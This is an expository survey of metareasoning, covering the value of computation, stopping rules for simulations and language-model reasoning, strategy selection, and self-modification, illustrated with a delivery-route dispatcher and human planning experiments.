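# From choosing computations to self-modification: how an agent controls and changes its own thinking

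## What an agent changes when it controls its own thinking

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning. An agent with limited computing power uses it to decide which calculations to run, in what order, and when to stop and act. Researchers in artificial intelligence and decision theory study it because nobody can build an ideally rational agent, one that weighs every available action and every consequence before it acts. The number of possible sequences of moves or inferences grows exponentially with their length, so even a much faster computer can search only slightly deeper, and any real agent has to leave some possibilities unexamined.

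Many of an agent's choices about what to compute affect only the decision at hand, but some have lasting effects. An agent may keep an answer for later use, turn a line of reasoning into a general rule, or alter the program that chooses its computations. Altering that program is a form of self-modification, a separate subject that concerns agents that change themselves.

Take a program that plans the route of a delivery van. Every morning it receives a list of stops and picks one of several routes through a city. It can simulate a route under randomly drawn traffic to see whether the van would finish on time, but each simulation takes a few seconds, and the van waits in the yard meanwhile. Call the program the dispatcher. Suppose that this morning the river road looks best so far. The dispatcher can now do five things about its own thinking:

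1. Run one more computation, such as another simulation of the river road.
2. Pick a strategy for this problem. The list has forty stops today, so it gives up comparing whole routes and always sends the van to the nearest stop remaining.
3. Store a result. It keeps the driving time it has just worked out for the river road on a Monday at eight, and looks the figure up next Monday.
4. Compile a general rule. Having reasoned its way through one wet morning, it adds "if it is raining and there is a stop north of the river, take the bridge", and on later wet mornings it follows the rule without simulating anything.
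5. Rewrite the procedure that does the choosing. It edits its own code so that it never again simulates a route whose first estimate is poor.

### The terms

At the *object level*, an agent chooses an action in the world, such as sending the van down the river road. At the *metalevel*, it chooses which computation to run before acting, for example by deciding whether to simulate the river road once more. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction for game-playing programs, where the object-level problem is which move to play and the metalevel problem is which future sequences of moves to explore.

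The distinction matters in practice because trying a bad option has different consequences at the two levels. Driving a slow route wastes an hour, while simulating it takes the same few seconds as simulating a fast one. Bandit algorithms, named after the slot machine, choose among options when every trial is an action with real consequences, so they sensibly avoid options that look bad. Hay and colleagues point out that this is a mistake in a program that is only simulating, since it neglects options it could have examined with little computation.

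The names for these levels vary across the literature. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja call action in the world the "ground level" and the reasoning that selects it the "object level". They would class a simulation of the river road as an object-level event, whereas Hay and colleagues treat it as a computation that the metalevel selects.

A *belief state* is everything the agent currently estimates about the value of its options, including the results of computations it has already run. If the dispatcher has simulated the river road ten times and the van finished on time in seven of them, those counts are part of its belief state. In a model from Hay and colleagues, an agent that starts out treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees *s* successes in *n* simulations, should estimate the chance of success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Seven out of ten gives 8/12,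 or about 0.67. An eleventh simulation would move the estimate to 0.69 if the van is on time and to 0.62 if it is late. If the dispatcher knows from long experience that the bridge route succeeds 65% of the time, it would still choose the river road after a good result but would switch to the bridge after a bad one. The possibility of such a switch gives a computation its value, which is the expected gain in the quality of the final decision minus what the agent loses by running the computation. A *metalevel policy* is a rule that specifies, for each belief state, which computation to run next or that the agent should stop and act.

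A *strategy* is a decision procedure that the agent chooses as a unit, such as always driving to the nearest remaining stop. A *stored result* is an answer or value estimate that the agent keeps from earlier reasoning and reuses, such as "river road, Monday, eight o'clock: 34 minutes". A *compiled rule* is a general condition-action rule that the agent makes from a finished piece of reasoning and later uses in its place, like the rule about rain and the bridge. The stored driving time applies only to the question that produced it, but the rule about rain also applies on mornings that the dispatcher has never reasoned about, which makes it both useful and dangerous.

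An agent's *utility function* is its explicit standard for ranking outcomes. The dispatcher's might award one point for each parcel delivered on time and subtract one for every ten pounds spent. An agent's *effective goal* is the goal that best explains what it does, which can differ from its utility function. Suppose the dispatcher compiled a rule against using the toll tunnel in a year when tolls were high. Tolls then fall, but the rule stays and parcels start to arrive late. Someone watching the van would conclude that the dispatcher's goal was to avoid tolls, although its utility function hasn't changed and would now give the tunnel route a higher score.

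### Where the idea came from

The proposal to assign an economic value to thinking dates from Matheson's *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (1968). Matheson began with a primary decision, formulated in just enough detail to structure the analysis. He then compared several procedures for analysing it further and selected the most economic. Each would supply information about uncertain quantities before the decision maker committed. Since these were whole procedures, his method covers choosing a strategy as well as choosing to run one more computation. Hay and colleagues trace the method to Howard's 1966 information value theory, which measures an observation's value by how much it can be expected to improve a decision.

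I. J. Good independently had the same idea that year, according to Hay and colleagues, and wanted to use it to control search in chess. He later coined the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally before acting. Such an agent can still make the wrong move if finding the right one would have taken more computation than it was worth.

Matheson and Good assigned a value to the analysis that goes into a decision. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, extended this approach to nearly everything inside the agent. He regards a step of reasoning as an action that changes only the agent's internal state, and he wants the agent to choose these actions by expected utility, as it chooses any others. Its options include changing its beliefs, preferences and plans, as well as how it represents a problem or approaches a task.

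Belief is the odd item on that list, and Doyle illustrates it with an everyday example. Each morning he packs his car and starts it without first checking that it works. Let *c* be the time it takes to pack and start the car, *C* the much longer time it takes to inspect it, and *p* the probability that it works. If he assumes that the car works and is wrong, he spends *c* and then *C* as well; if he doubts it, he spends *C* whatever happens. Making the assumption therefore takes less time on average whenever *pC* is greater than *c*. If packing and starting take two minutes and an inspection takes thirty, that means any *p* above one in fifteen. He would save time by "believing" in a car that starts only one morning in ten, because turning the key is a quick way to find out. This is a good reason to act on the assumption, but not a reason to think it true. Doyle recognizes part of this problem,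 since he considers it wishful thinking to adopt assumptions purely for their usefulness, whatever their probability. But even a rule that weighs both usefulness and probability can leave an agent holding an assumption far more firmly than its evidence warrants, if the agent later treats the assumption as an estimate.

Doyle also distinguishes two ways for an agent to govern its reasoning. It can control the path and amount of reasoning directly, as the dispatcher does when it orders another simulation. Or it can select "laws of thought", rules that regulate its automatic reasoning from then on. In most systems of his day, he notes, the designer worked out which guesses were worth making and wrote them in as rules, but he saw no reason why the agent could not do this itself.

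To reason about its own procedures, rather than edit them blindly and see what happens, an agent needs a description of them. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) proposed a program that describes itself in a single language, so that it can reason about its various aspects in the same terms. A record of past reasoning also helps. Cox and Raja describe Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that records the decisions it makes while explaining unusual events. When an explanation fails, a learning component uses this record to work out why the reasoning failed and sets goals for what the program should learn next. The dispatcher would need something similar to discover that its parcels are late because of an old rule about tolls and not because of traffic.

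### How the five changes differ

The changes an agent makes to its own thinking differ in how long they last. Doyle distinguishes singular intentions, which an agent drops once it has carried them out, from standing intentions, which it obeys until it abandons them. Ordering one more simulation is a singular intention. Standing intentions include compiled rules and Doyle's laws of thought, which concern the agent's own make-up and which it can follow without further thought.

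Another measure is how many later decisions the change affects, and how long the change lasts is a poor guide to that number. An agent may store a driving time for Christmas Eve all year and use it on only one morning. If it rewrites its procedure for choosing and keeps the new version for only a week, that change still affects every decision it makes that week.

The remaining measure is whether the change can alter the standard by which the agent judges later changes. That standard consists of the utility function and the test a proposed change must pass. Suppose the dispatcher adopts a new rule only if the rule improves its score over a hundred simulated mornings. A rewrite that shortens the test to five mornings leaves the utility function unchanged but lets in rules that the old test would have rejected.

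| Change | How long it lasts | Later decisions it governs | Can it alter the standard for later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one more computation | Until the van leaves, unless the agent stores the result | None beyond today's | No, though it can alter the estimates that the agent feeds into the standard |
| Pick a strategy for this problem | Until the agent solves the problem | None beyond today's, but it shapes every computation in today's | No |
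| Store a result | Until the agent deletes or replaces it | Those that look up the same case | No, though a stale figure can distort a later test |
| Compile a general rule | Until the agent removes it | Every one that meets its conditions, foreseen or not | Only if the rule applies to the agent's own reasoning |
| Rewrite the choosing procedure | Until the next rewrite | Potentially all of them | Yes, if the rewrite reaches the test or the utility function |

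The changes in the last column deserve the most suspicion, because they alter the standard for judging changes and so raise the question of whose standard to use. Doyle considers a narrower version of this problem. An intended change usually leaves open what else in the agent should change with it, so the agent has to choose among possible successor states. It can rank them by its current preferences, which Doyle calls predicted conservatism. Or it can consult the preferences each successor would have and accept only one that ranks itself at least as high as all the others, which he calls ratified conservatism. For example, a dispatcher might consider whether to stop caring about punctuality. It would reject the change under its present preferences, since parcels would arrive late. But the successor, which cares only about money, would be satisfied with itself and so pass the ratification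 test. A successor that cared only about punctuality and spent without limit would very likely pass too. Ratification alone therefore rules out successors that would rather be different, but does little to choose among the rest.

### Two questions about control of thinking

In a loose sense, self-modification is any lasting change that an agent makes to how it will decide later. By that definition, the dispatcher modifies itself as soon as it writes down Monday's driving time. Stricter definitions add further conditions, but differ on which ones. How long a change lasts and how much it affects are of limited help in drawing a boundary between control of thinking and self-modification, because both come in degrees. The power to alter the standard looks more like a difference in kind, but a compiled rule may have that power even if no one, including the agent, intended it.

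Controlling its own thinking changes an agent's beliefs, since computations are meant to do that, but it might change them in a direction that the evidence does not support. Doyle remarks that an agent that strongly desires the option it has tentatively selected may do unusually little work on the alternatives and stop too soon. For example, a dispatcher that prefers the river road could run every simulation honestly and still form a biased picture of the city because of which routes it chose to simulate and when it stopped.

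There is some reason to expect an agent's goals to be stable. Doyle observes that learning, planning and deliberation need not involve revising desires, and he thinks people are right to be timid about revising them: "Once one starts changing one's fundamentals, anything can happen." If goals changed only when an agent set out to revise them, a designer could guard the utility function and leave the rest of the agent's thinking alone. But that guard would not catch the problem with the dispatcher that still avoids the toll tunnel, because its utility function is intact.

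## Choosing the next computation and deciding when to stop

The smallest of the dispatcher's five changes is to run one more simulation. In the earlier example, the dispatcher would choose the river road, at 0.692, if an eleventh simulation gave a good result, and the bridge, at 0.65, if it gave a bad one. Weighted by the probabilities of the two results, the chosen route is worth 0.678 on average, compared with 0.667 if the van leaves now. The simulation is therefore worth about 0.012 before accounting for the resources it uses.

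### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this calculation its general form in 1991. They defined the value of a computation, according to Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, as the expected improvement in decision quality from performing it and continuing optimally afterwards, minus its cost. For a computation *c* in a belief state *b*:

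VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[*V*(*b′*)] − max μ(*b*) − cost(*c*)

The term max μ(*b*) is the estimated value of the option that looks best now, which is what the agent can expect if it acts at once. *b′* is the belief state after the result comes in, and E averages over the results the agent considers possible. *V*(*b′*) is the value of being in that state and making the best use of any further computations, minus the penalty for running them. The agent should run the computation with the highest value and stop when none has a positive value.

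*V*(*b′*) is difficult to calculate because it depends on everything the agent might compute later. The calculation for the eleventh simulation used max μ(*b′*) instead, on the assumption that the van would leave straight afterwards. This substitution gives the *myopic* value of a computation.

High information is a weak reason to run a computation, because the most informative computation may not be the most valuable. Tuisov (2026) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation* with an agent that must guess two hidden bits. Suppose the first bit is a fair coin and the second is 1 with probability 0.1, but a wrong guess about the second incurs a hundred times the loss. Revealing the first bit yields more information (1 bit against 0.47), yet it is worth only a twentieth as much to the agent. Other choices of the numbers can make this disparity arbitrarily large. Low information, however,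 is a good reason to skip a computation when losses have an upper limit *L*, because a result carrying *I* nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) about everything that determines the loss has a myopic value of at most *L*√(*I*/2).

### Deliberation as a decision process

To define *V* exactly, Hay and colleagues treat the whole deliberation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices in which each action leads to a new state with a known probability and earns a reward. Their metalevel decision process has these parts:

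- A state is the sequence of results obtained so far. The process starts from the empty sequence, and one extra state marks the end.
- In each state the agent can run any available computation, or stop.
- A computation adds its result to the sequence, with the probability that the agent's model assigns to that result given the earlier ones. Stopping leads to the end state.
- Each computation earns a reward of −*c*, where *c* is a fixed cost. Stopping earns max μ(*s*), the estimated value of the best option given the results in state *s*.

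A metalevel policy that runs *N* computations before stopping therefore has value E[max μ − *cN*], and *V* is the value of the best such policy.

The reward for stopping is the agent's estimate, because nobody has driven the route yet. A policy can be optimal in this process and still serve the agent badly if the agent's model of the simulations is wrong. Tuisov lists this among the limits of the approach and notes that a misspecified model can lead the agent to rank its computations in the wrong order.

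### A worked example

The following case adapts an example from Hay and colleagues. An agent must choose between a safe option that yields 0.5 and a risky option that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The risky option's chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Before choosing, the agent can simulate the risky option as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts 0.005 from its payoff.

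Each success doubles the odds that the true chance is 2/3, and each failure halves them. The odds therefore depend only on *d*, the number of successes minus the number of failures, and equal 2 to the power *d*. After one success, the odds are 2 to 1, so the risky option has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.556.

| *d* | Odds for 2/3 | Expected payoff of the risky option | Value of acting now | Myopic gain from one simulation, before cost | Net value of simulating once more, then continuing optimally |
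|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.499 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.509 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.028 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.599 |

At the start *d* is 0 and the two options tie. The first simulation succeeds half the time, in which case the agent takes the risky option, with an expected value of 0.556. Otherwise it takes the safe option, with a value of 0.5. The average is 0.528, a gain of 0.028 for a cost of 0.005. After either result the myopic gain from another simulation is zero, so an agent that follows the myopic rule stops there, with a net value of 0.523.

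Suppose instead that the agent continues until *d* reaches 2 or −2. Each pair of simulations gets it there with probability 5/9 and returns it to *d* = 0 with probability 4/9, since one success and one failure in either order have probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3. (Hay and colleagues mistakenly print 1/3 for this probability.) The agent needs 9/5 pairs on average, or 3.6 simulations, which cost 0.018. It finishes equally often at 2, with 0.6, and at −2, with 0.5, so it averages 0.55 before costs and 0.532 after them. No other stopping rule does better, because at *d* = 2 or −2 another simulation costs slightly more than it gains.

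### Why the myopic rule stops early

A simulation has value only if its result can change the agent's choice to a better one. At *d* = 1 the agent favours the risky option. One failure would take it back to a tie, where switching gains nothing, and only two failures in a row would make it prefer the safe option. The myopic rule accounts for only one simulation ahead, so it assigns no value to either step.

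For the same reason, a myopic agent can fail to start simulating. If the safe option is worth 0.55 instead of 0.5, the first simulation has a myopic gain of 0.003, which is less than its cost, so the agent takes the safe option immediately. An agent that simulates until *d* is 2 or −1 would net 0.558. The myopic rule does better as the cost of computation rises. In the original example, stopping after one simulation is optimal when each simulation costs more than about 0.0085, but not so much that even the first isn't worth running.

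When the myopic rule is wrong about when to stop, it stops too early. Hay and colleagues prove that wherever the myopic rule runs some computation, the optimal policy also continues. This is because the optimal policy could always compute once and then stop, so if doing that is better than acting now, the best plan must also be better than acting now. A designer can therefore trust a myopic rule's decision to continue and should doubt only its decision to stop.

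A second theorem says that the myopic rule is also right to stop in a state if it would stop in every state the agent could reach from there. The worked example never meets this condition, since *d* can always return to 0. The condition can be met in a slightly different model, where the risky option's chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, as in the dispatcher's estimates of the river road. As results accumulate, the most that a new one can move the average shrinks, and so does the largest possible myopic gain. Once that largest gain falls below the cost of a computation, it stays there, so the condition is met. For a safe option worth λ, Hay and colleagues show that the optimal policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 computations, which is 47 when λ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.005.

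Without such a condition, the number of computations has no fixed maximum, but the expected number under the optimal policy is always at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. The optimal policy can't gain more than perfect information would bring, and it never does worse than acting at once, so the expected total cost of its computations can't exceed that gain. In the worked example, knowing the true chance of success would raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.583. Dividing the gain of 0.083 by the cost of 0.005 per simulation gives a limit of 16.7 simulations, well above the 3.6 that the optimal policy uses on average.

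About one run in 650 is still undecided after sixteen simulations, and by the time such a run ends, the agent has spent more on simulations than perfect information was worth at the outset. Continuing is still rational at *d* = 0, because the agent is exactly where it began. It can't recover what it has already spent, and one more simulation is worth as much as the first was. A designer who caps total spending at the value of the decision will therefore sometimes stop the agent when more thinking is still worthwhile.

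### Bandit rules solve a different problem

UCB1, a widely used bandit rule, scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus, and tries the option with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries an option more often and grows slowly with the total number of trials. The rule is designed to keep *cumulative regret* low, the payoff lost over all trials by not always choosing the best option. An agent that only simulates should instead care about *simple regret*, the loss in the one choice it finally makes.

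UCB1 also has no rule for stopping, because it was designed for an endless series of trials. In the worked example it would go on indefinitely and spend some trials on the safe option, whose payoff the agent already knows. On problems with 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that UCB1 did considerably worse than rules based on the value of information at every fixed number of simulations they tested. They also altered a Go program that used UCT, which applies UCB1 at every position in a tree of possible moves. The altered program used a value-of-information rule and a stopping threshold at the first move, and UCT for the moves after it. It won 64% of its games against the original on a small board with 10,000 simulations per move.

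UCT can still be a useful approximation. Tuisov derives it from the value of a computation for choosing the move the program must actually make. The derivation looks only one step ahead, then treats each position in the tree as a separate choice, and finally replaces the expected gain with an optimistic bound. These steps leave out the size of the gap between the leading moves and the chance that a discovery deep in the tree will change the choice at the top.

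Choosing computations also rules out a shortcut that works in many bandit problems, where an agent can compute a number for each option from that option's record alone and always try the option with the highest number. Hay and colleagues give a counterexample in which one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each value is equally likely, and inspecting either option reduces the payoff by 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent should inspect the first option first, for an expected payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 if it starts with the second. If the known value is 1, it should start with the second, for 1.20 compared with 1.14. The first two options are the same in both cases, so no score based only on an option's own record can order them correctly in both.

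### Better approximations and their limits

The *blinkered* rule lies between the myopic rule and the optimal policy. For each option, the agent calculates what it could gain from any number of simulations of that option alone, with the value of the best other option fixed at its current estimate. It then simulates the option with the largest net gain. The method requires each computation to give information about only one option. In the worked example, only the risky option is worth simulating, so the blinkered rule is optimal and achieves the full 0.532. On Hay and colleagues' problems with 25 options, it had clearly lower regret than the alternatives. The myopic rule stopped improving because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice.

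The blinkered rule misses plans that combine results about several options. In the counterexample with the known value at 0, inspecting the second option and then acting yields 0.8, less than the 1.0 from acting immediately. But inspecting the second option yields 1.01 if the agent then inspects the first option when the result is bad.

An exact solution has to consider all such combinations. The worked example was easy because the single number *d* summarizes every sequence of results, but most problems have no such summary. The number of belief states grows exponentially with the number of quantities the agent might examine, as Consul and colleagues point out for planning problems, and solving for *V* is generally as hard as the search the agent wanted to control. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that optimal metareasoning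 is harder than optimal reasoning for a general class of problems. An agent that tried to limit its metareasoning by reasoning about it would face the same difficulty one level up. Sezener concludes that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same decision with more computation, but that a modest amount can do better than either.

Before costs, the true value of a computation is at least its myopic value and at most the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. Consul and colleagues describe a practical compromise that takes a weighted average of such figures and subtracts a weighted cost, with weights that the agent can learn from experience. In the worked example, the bounds are 0.028 and 0.083, and the first simulation is worth 0.037 before its own cost.

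### Stopping rules for language models

Researchers have also applied these ideas to language models, which can write more reasoning, draw more candidate answers or revise a draft before answering. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats the simplest case, drawing candidates, as the "Pandora's box" problem, in which a decision maker pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize found. The model should stop once its best score reaches the threshold where the expected improvement from one more candidate equals the deduction for drawing it. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and each draw deducts 0.005 from the final score, the model should stop at the first answer that scores 0.9 or more. However, setting the threshold requires knowing how the scores are distributed, and no single stopping rule stays within a fixed distance of the optimum for every distribution.

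In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three commercial models revise code for 50 programming tasks, ten times each. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They prove that if returns always diminish in this way, the same score threshold is optimal at every round. Their proof also implies that the myopic rule finds that threshold. The program keeps its best code so far, so once another round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be, which is the condition in Hay and colleagues' second theorem. On 50 new tasks, the threshold balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds they tried, for all three models. This is good evidence that the threshold works for code with automatic tests, which give each draft a reliable score.

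The benefit of further computation doesn't always shrink steadily. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, note that when gains can rise again, continuing through an unhelpful step may be worthwhile, as it is at *d* = 1 in the worked example. They trained a policy for control tasks to decide when to stop refining its choice of action. It used an average of 3.3 out of a possible eight steps. It earned more reward than the best policy with a fixed number of steps on seven of twelve tasks, less on four and the same on one. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a separate small model to monitor an agent's reasoning and cut it off. In two simulated environments, the agent succeeded more often than under most fixed limits and used less text than when it reasoned to the end.

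A more basic objection is to the claim that a computation can't make the expected decision worse, leaving aside the resources it uses. The usual proof is that the agent could always ignore the result. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* that many language model agents can't do this, because the same model proposes and evaluates actions, and its evaluation becomes the decision. They tested whether agents benefit from simulating alternatives when the model is uncertain about its next words. On a fact-checking task, greater uncertainty went with a larger benefit for one model (a correlation of 0.43) and a smaller one for another (−0.16). Uncertainty may mean that there are several good options to compare, or that the model lacks the evidence to compare them. Reversing the rule that decided when to simulate cut success rates by 23 to 37 percentage points in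 three environments.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns expected value by the agent's own beliefs and assumes that the agent can disregard what it computed. But they show that a designer has to check both assumptions before treating extra thinking as harmless. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, likewise point to studies in which longer reasoning was often unrelated to correctness and sometimes reduced it. Such correlations are hard to interpret, because harder problems tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes keeping the model and the problem fixed, assigning the reasoning budget at random, and measuring how the chance of a correct answer changes. This would estimate the effect of further computation directly.

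A good stopping rule also does little to help a model that started badly. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite a performance loss of nearly 20% when models commit early to a poor approach, which later checking seldom corrects. They propose that a model assess how difficult a task is before generating an answer, but they haven't tested this.

### What has changed

Tool use complicates the account of what a computation changes. Reading a web page only gives an agent information, but submitting a form also acts on the world. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore does not count every tool call as a metalevel computation, and Tuisov's framework excludes any internal step that affects the outside world.

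A simulation like those in the worked example changes only the agent's belief state. It raises or lowers *d*, and the estimate for the risky option moves with it. Selective simulation may bias such estimates, but the payoffs, the penalty for each simulation and the stopping rule stay the same. If the agent then discards its results, it starts its next decision with the same beliefs it had at the start of this one.

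## Choosing a strategy and learning which strategy to use

Calculating that an eleventh simulation is worth about 0.012 also takes computation, and the van waits in the yard while the calculation runs. If the calculation takes longer than the simulation, the dispatcher would do better to run the simulation without calculating its value first. But finding out whether it takes longer would require another computation, which would also take time and might not be worth doing.

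### The regress

Economists met this problem when they tried to model people for whom thinking takes effort. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) describes it as a series of problems. Let P be the original problem, such as finding the best route. Accounting for the effort of solving P gives a second problem, F(P), which asks how much effort to spend looking for the best route. F(P) is often more complicated than P, and it leaves out the effort of solving F(P) itself. Including that effort gives a third problem, and so on without end. An agent that can't solve P perfectly because of the effort required has no obvious way to solve F(P) perfectly either.

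Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether the series can end. In an example adapted from his, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has all the information it needs but doesn't know the answer. Lipman treats this as uncertainty about the state of the world. Some of the states the agent considers possible are logically impossible, and computation rules them out. So besides choosing a prize right away, the agent can first test the number on a calculator. If it doesn't know whether the calculator can handle the number, it can buy a book of algorithms, but it may be unsure about the book as well.

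Lipman begins with the available actions and adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them. He then adds a second level of procedures, for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the first, and continues in the same way. He wants to reach a fixed point, a set of options to which another round would add nothing. Going through every finite level generally isn't enough, because a procedure might run a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on through every level, and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the series using transfinite numbers, which extend counting past all the whole numbers. He proves that the extended series always reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation. The agent's options then include every way of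 improving its view of those options, and Lipman argues that it must choose whichever seems best to it.

This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to model a limited agent as using the optimal procedure, provided that "optimal" means best in the agent's own view, which may be badly mistaken. It is less useful for building an agent, because Lipman proves that a suitable set of options exists but does not show how to construct it, and he takes the agent's initial perceptions as given. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

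Conlisk doubts that such series often converge, or that the limit would describe a real decision maker. He concludes that the regress has to be ended by something other than optimization, such as learning or adaptation, and suggests that economists model P and F(P) and ignore the rest. The two positions are compatible, since Lipman defends the idea of a best procedure and Conlisk asks how anyone could come to use one. Conlisk's question is more pressing for a designer, because at some level the dispatcher needs a rule that it follows without first evaluating it. The designer can fix the rule in advance, for example "always run ten simulations", or let the dispatcher learn one over many mornings, which spreads the work of finding it over all of them.

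Learning leads to the optimal amount of effort only under conditions that Conlisk calls delicate. The agent must face a long run of problems, all hard enough for the effort of thinking to matter. The best amount of effort must be the same for each problem, and the agent must converge on it. The dispatcher's problems don't meet the equal-effort condition, because a list of forty stops may need a different amount of thought from a list of ten. But the dispatcher could learn how the best amount of effort depends on the list, and then only that relationship would have to stay the same from one morning to the next.

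### Predicting what a strategy will yield

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, apply this idea to whole strategies. For each strategy, the agent learns to predict the payoff and the time it will take from features of the problem, such as the number of stops. If *c* is the cost of a unit of time, the agent chooses the strategy with the highest value of

predicted payoff − *c* × predicted time

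To choose a strategy, the agent predicts the reward and the time each one will take, then makes one comparison. It doesn't evaluate whether making these predictions is worthwhile, so the regress of reasoning about how to reason stops there. After using a strategy, the agent knows the actual reward and time, and can correct both predictions.

Sorting shows why the features matter. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and places it among those already sorted. For 64 items, it needs 63 comparisons if the list is already in order but 2,016 if the list is reversed. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, needs 192 either way. If nine in ten lists are already in order and the rest are reversed, insertion sort averages 258 comparisons, so an agent that tracks only each method's average will settle on merge sort. An agent that checks the first few items to predict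 each method's effort will use insertion sort on the ordered lists and merge sort on the reversed ones, averaging 76 comparisons plus the effort of checking.

If people learn from reward alone, without regard to features, they should therefore come to favour one method for all lists, whereas the predictive account implies that their choice will vary with the list. *Algorithm Selection by Rational Metareasoning as a Model of Human Strategy Selection* (Lieder and colleagues, 2014) tested its theory in an experiment on sorting, which became the first experiment in Lieder and Griffiths. People quickly learned to choose between strategies adaptively, and their choices fitted the model but not earlier theories of strategy selection. The paper's method for selecting strategies also outperformed existing techniques for choosing sorting algorithms on a computer.

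This evidence doesn't exclude every account based on reward. A person who kept separate tallies for ordered and reversed lists would also learn to switch, without predicting time or payoff. The accounts differ most clearly on unfamiliar problems. If a list is twice as long as any the person has sorted, a tally has no entry for it, but the person can still make a prediction from its length. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) combine elements of both accounts in *Learning to select computations*. They suggest that people learn to predict the value of mental operations from features of the task and of their own current beliefs. They also cite evidence that people sometimes do this by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts estimates after each reward without modelling how an operation produces its result.

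### What people learn from practice and from teaching

Planning is hard to observe, so researchers have devised a task that records it as clicks on a screen. In the version that Consul and colleagues used, a participant sees a map of locations that hide gains and losses. The participant can click on as many locations as they like, paying a fee to reveal each value, and must then follow one path to an end point. Each click counts as one planning operation. The participant's score is the rewards on the chosen path minus the fees, and the researchers can compare it with the score of a computed strategy. The method assumes that people ration their private thinking in much the same way as they ration clicks.

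People can score far below a good strategy in this task. On one map, every path to each of four destinations ran through a location with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss, which is an expected loss of 150 points. Clicking to check the location deducted 10 points. A computed strategy that picked a destination, checked the dangerous location and switched destinations if it found the loss averaged 41 points on five examples of the map. The 26 people who planned on the same examples averaged −80. A computed strategy that never reconsidered its first choice of destination also averaged about −80, but over 5,000 random versions of the map rather than these five.

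Practice narrows such gaps, at least on some tasks. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that people gradually learn to make more rational use of fallible heuristics. Consul and colleagues asked whether teaching could do better than practice. They recruited 168 people to plan flights across a network with ten possible final destinations, where rewards varied more the further away they were. The best approach was therefore to inspect the destinations, commit to a good one, and then plan a path to it. Before fifteen test rounds, participants had ten rounds of one of four kinds of training:

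- One group watched demonstrations of a strategy that a program had computed for this network.
- Another watched demonstrations of a strategy for a smaller version with two destinations, the largest that an older program could handle.
- A third planned on a three-step map and received feedback on every click. A poor click brought a message with the better choice and a time penalty in proportion to the error.
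- The last group practised on the full network with no feedback.

The group that saw the right strategy averaged 204 points a round, compared with 177 for the group that only practiced, a modest effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The group with optimal feedback averaged 167, which was not significantly different from practice alone.

The feedback probably failed more because the map was small than because feedback itself is ineffective. Consul and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who received feedback learned the computed strategies, remembered them and used them in new environments with a similar structure. Video demonstrations worked equally well in that study. Feedback on a three-step problem may teach people little about a network where the main difficulty is deciding which of ten destinations to inspect.

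A second experiment used the map with the hidden 1,500-point loss. People who watched demonstrations of the strategy that checks for the loss and switches destination did better than every other group. They outperformed people who only practised by 0.51 standard deviations, and people who watched a strategy that never switches by 0.72. Because the second gap is larger, a demonstration of the wrong strategy may be worse than none, though this isn't a direct comparison of those two groups.

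These averages leave out some participants. Consul and colleagues excluded anyone who made no clicks in more than half of the test rounds, which removed 7 of the 168 people in the first experiment but 30 of the 199 who finished the second. They assumed these people were rushing, which is plausible when a 10-point click can prevent such a large loss. But the results therefore describe people who were already willing to plan. Scores still varied widely among those who remained. In the group of 26 people that averaged −80, the standard deviation was 74.

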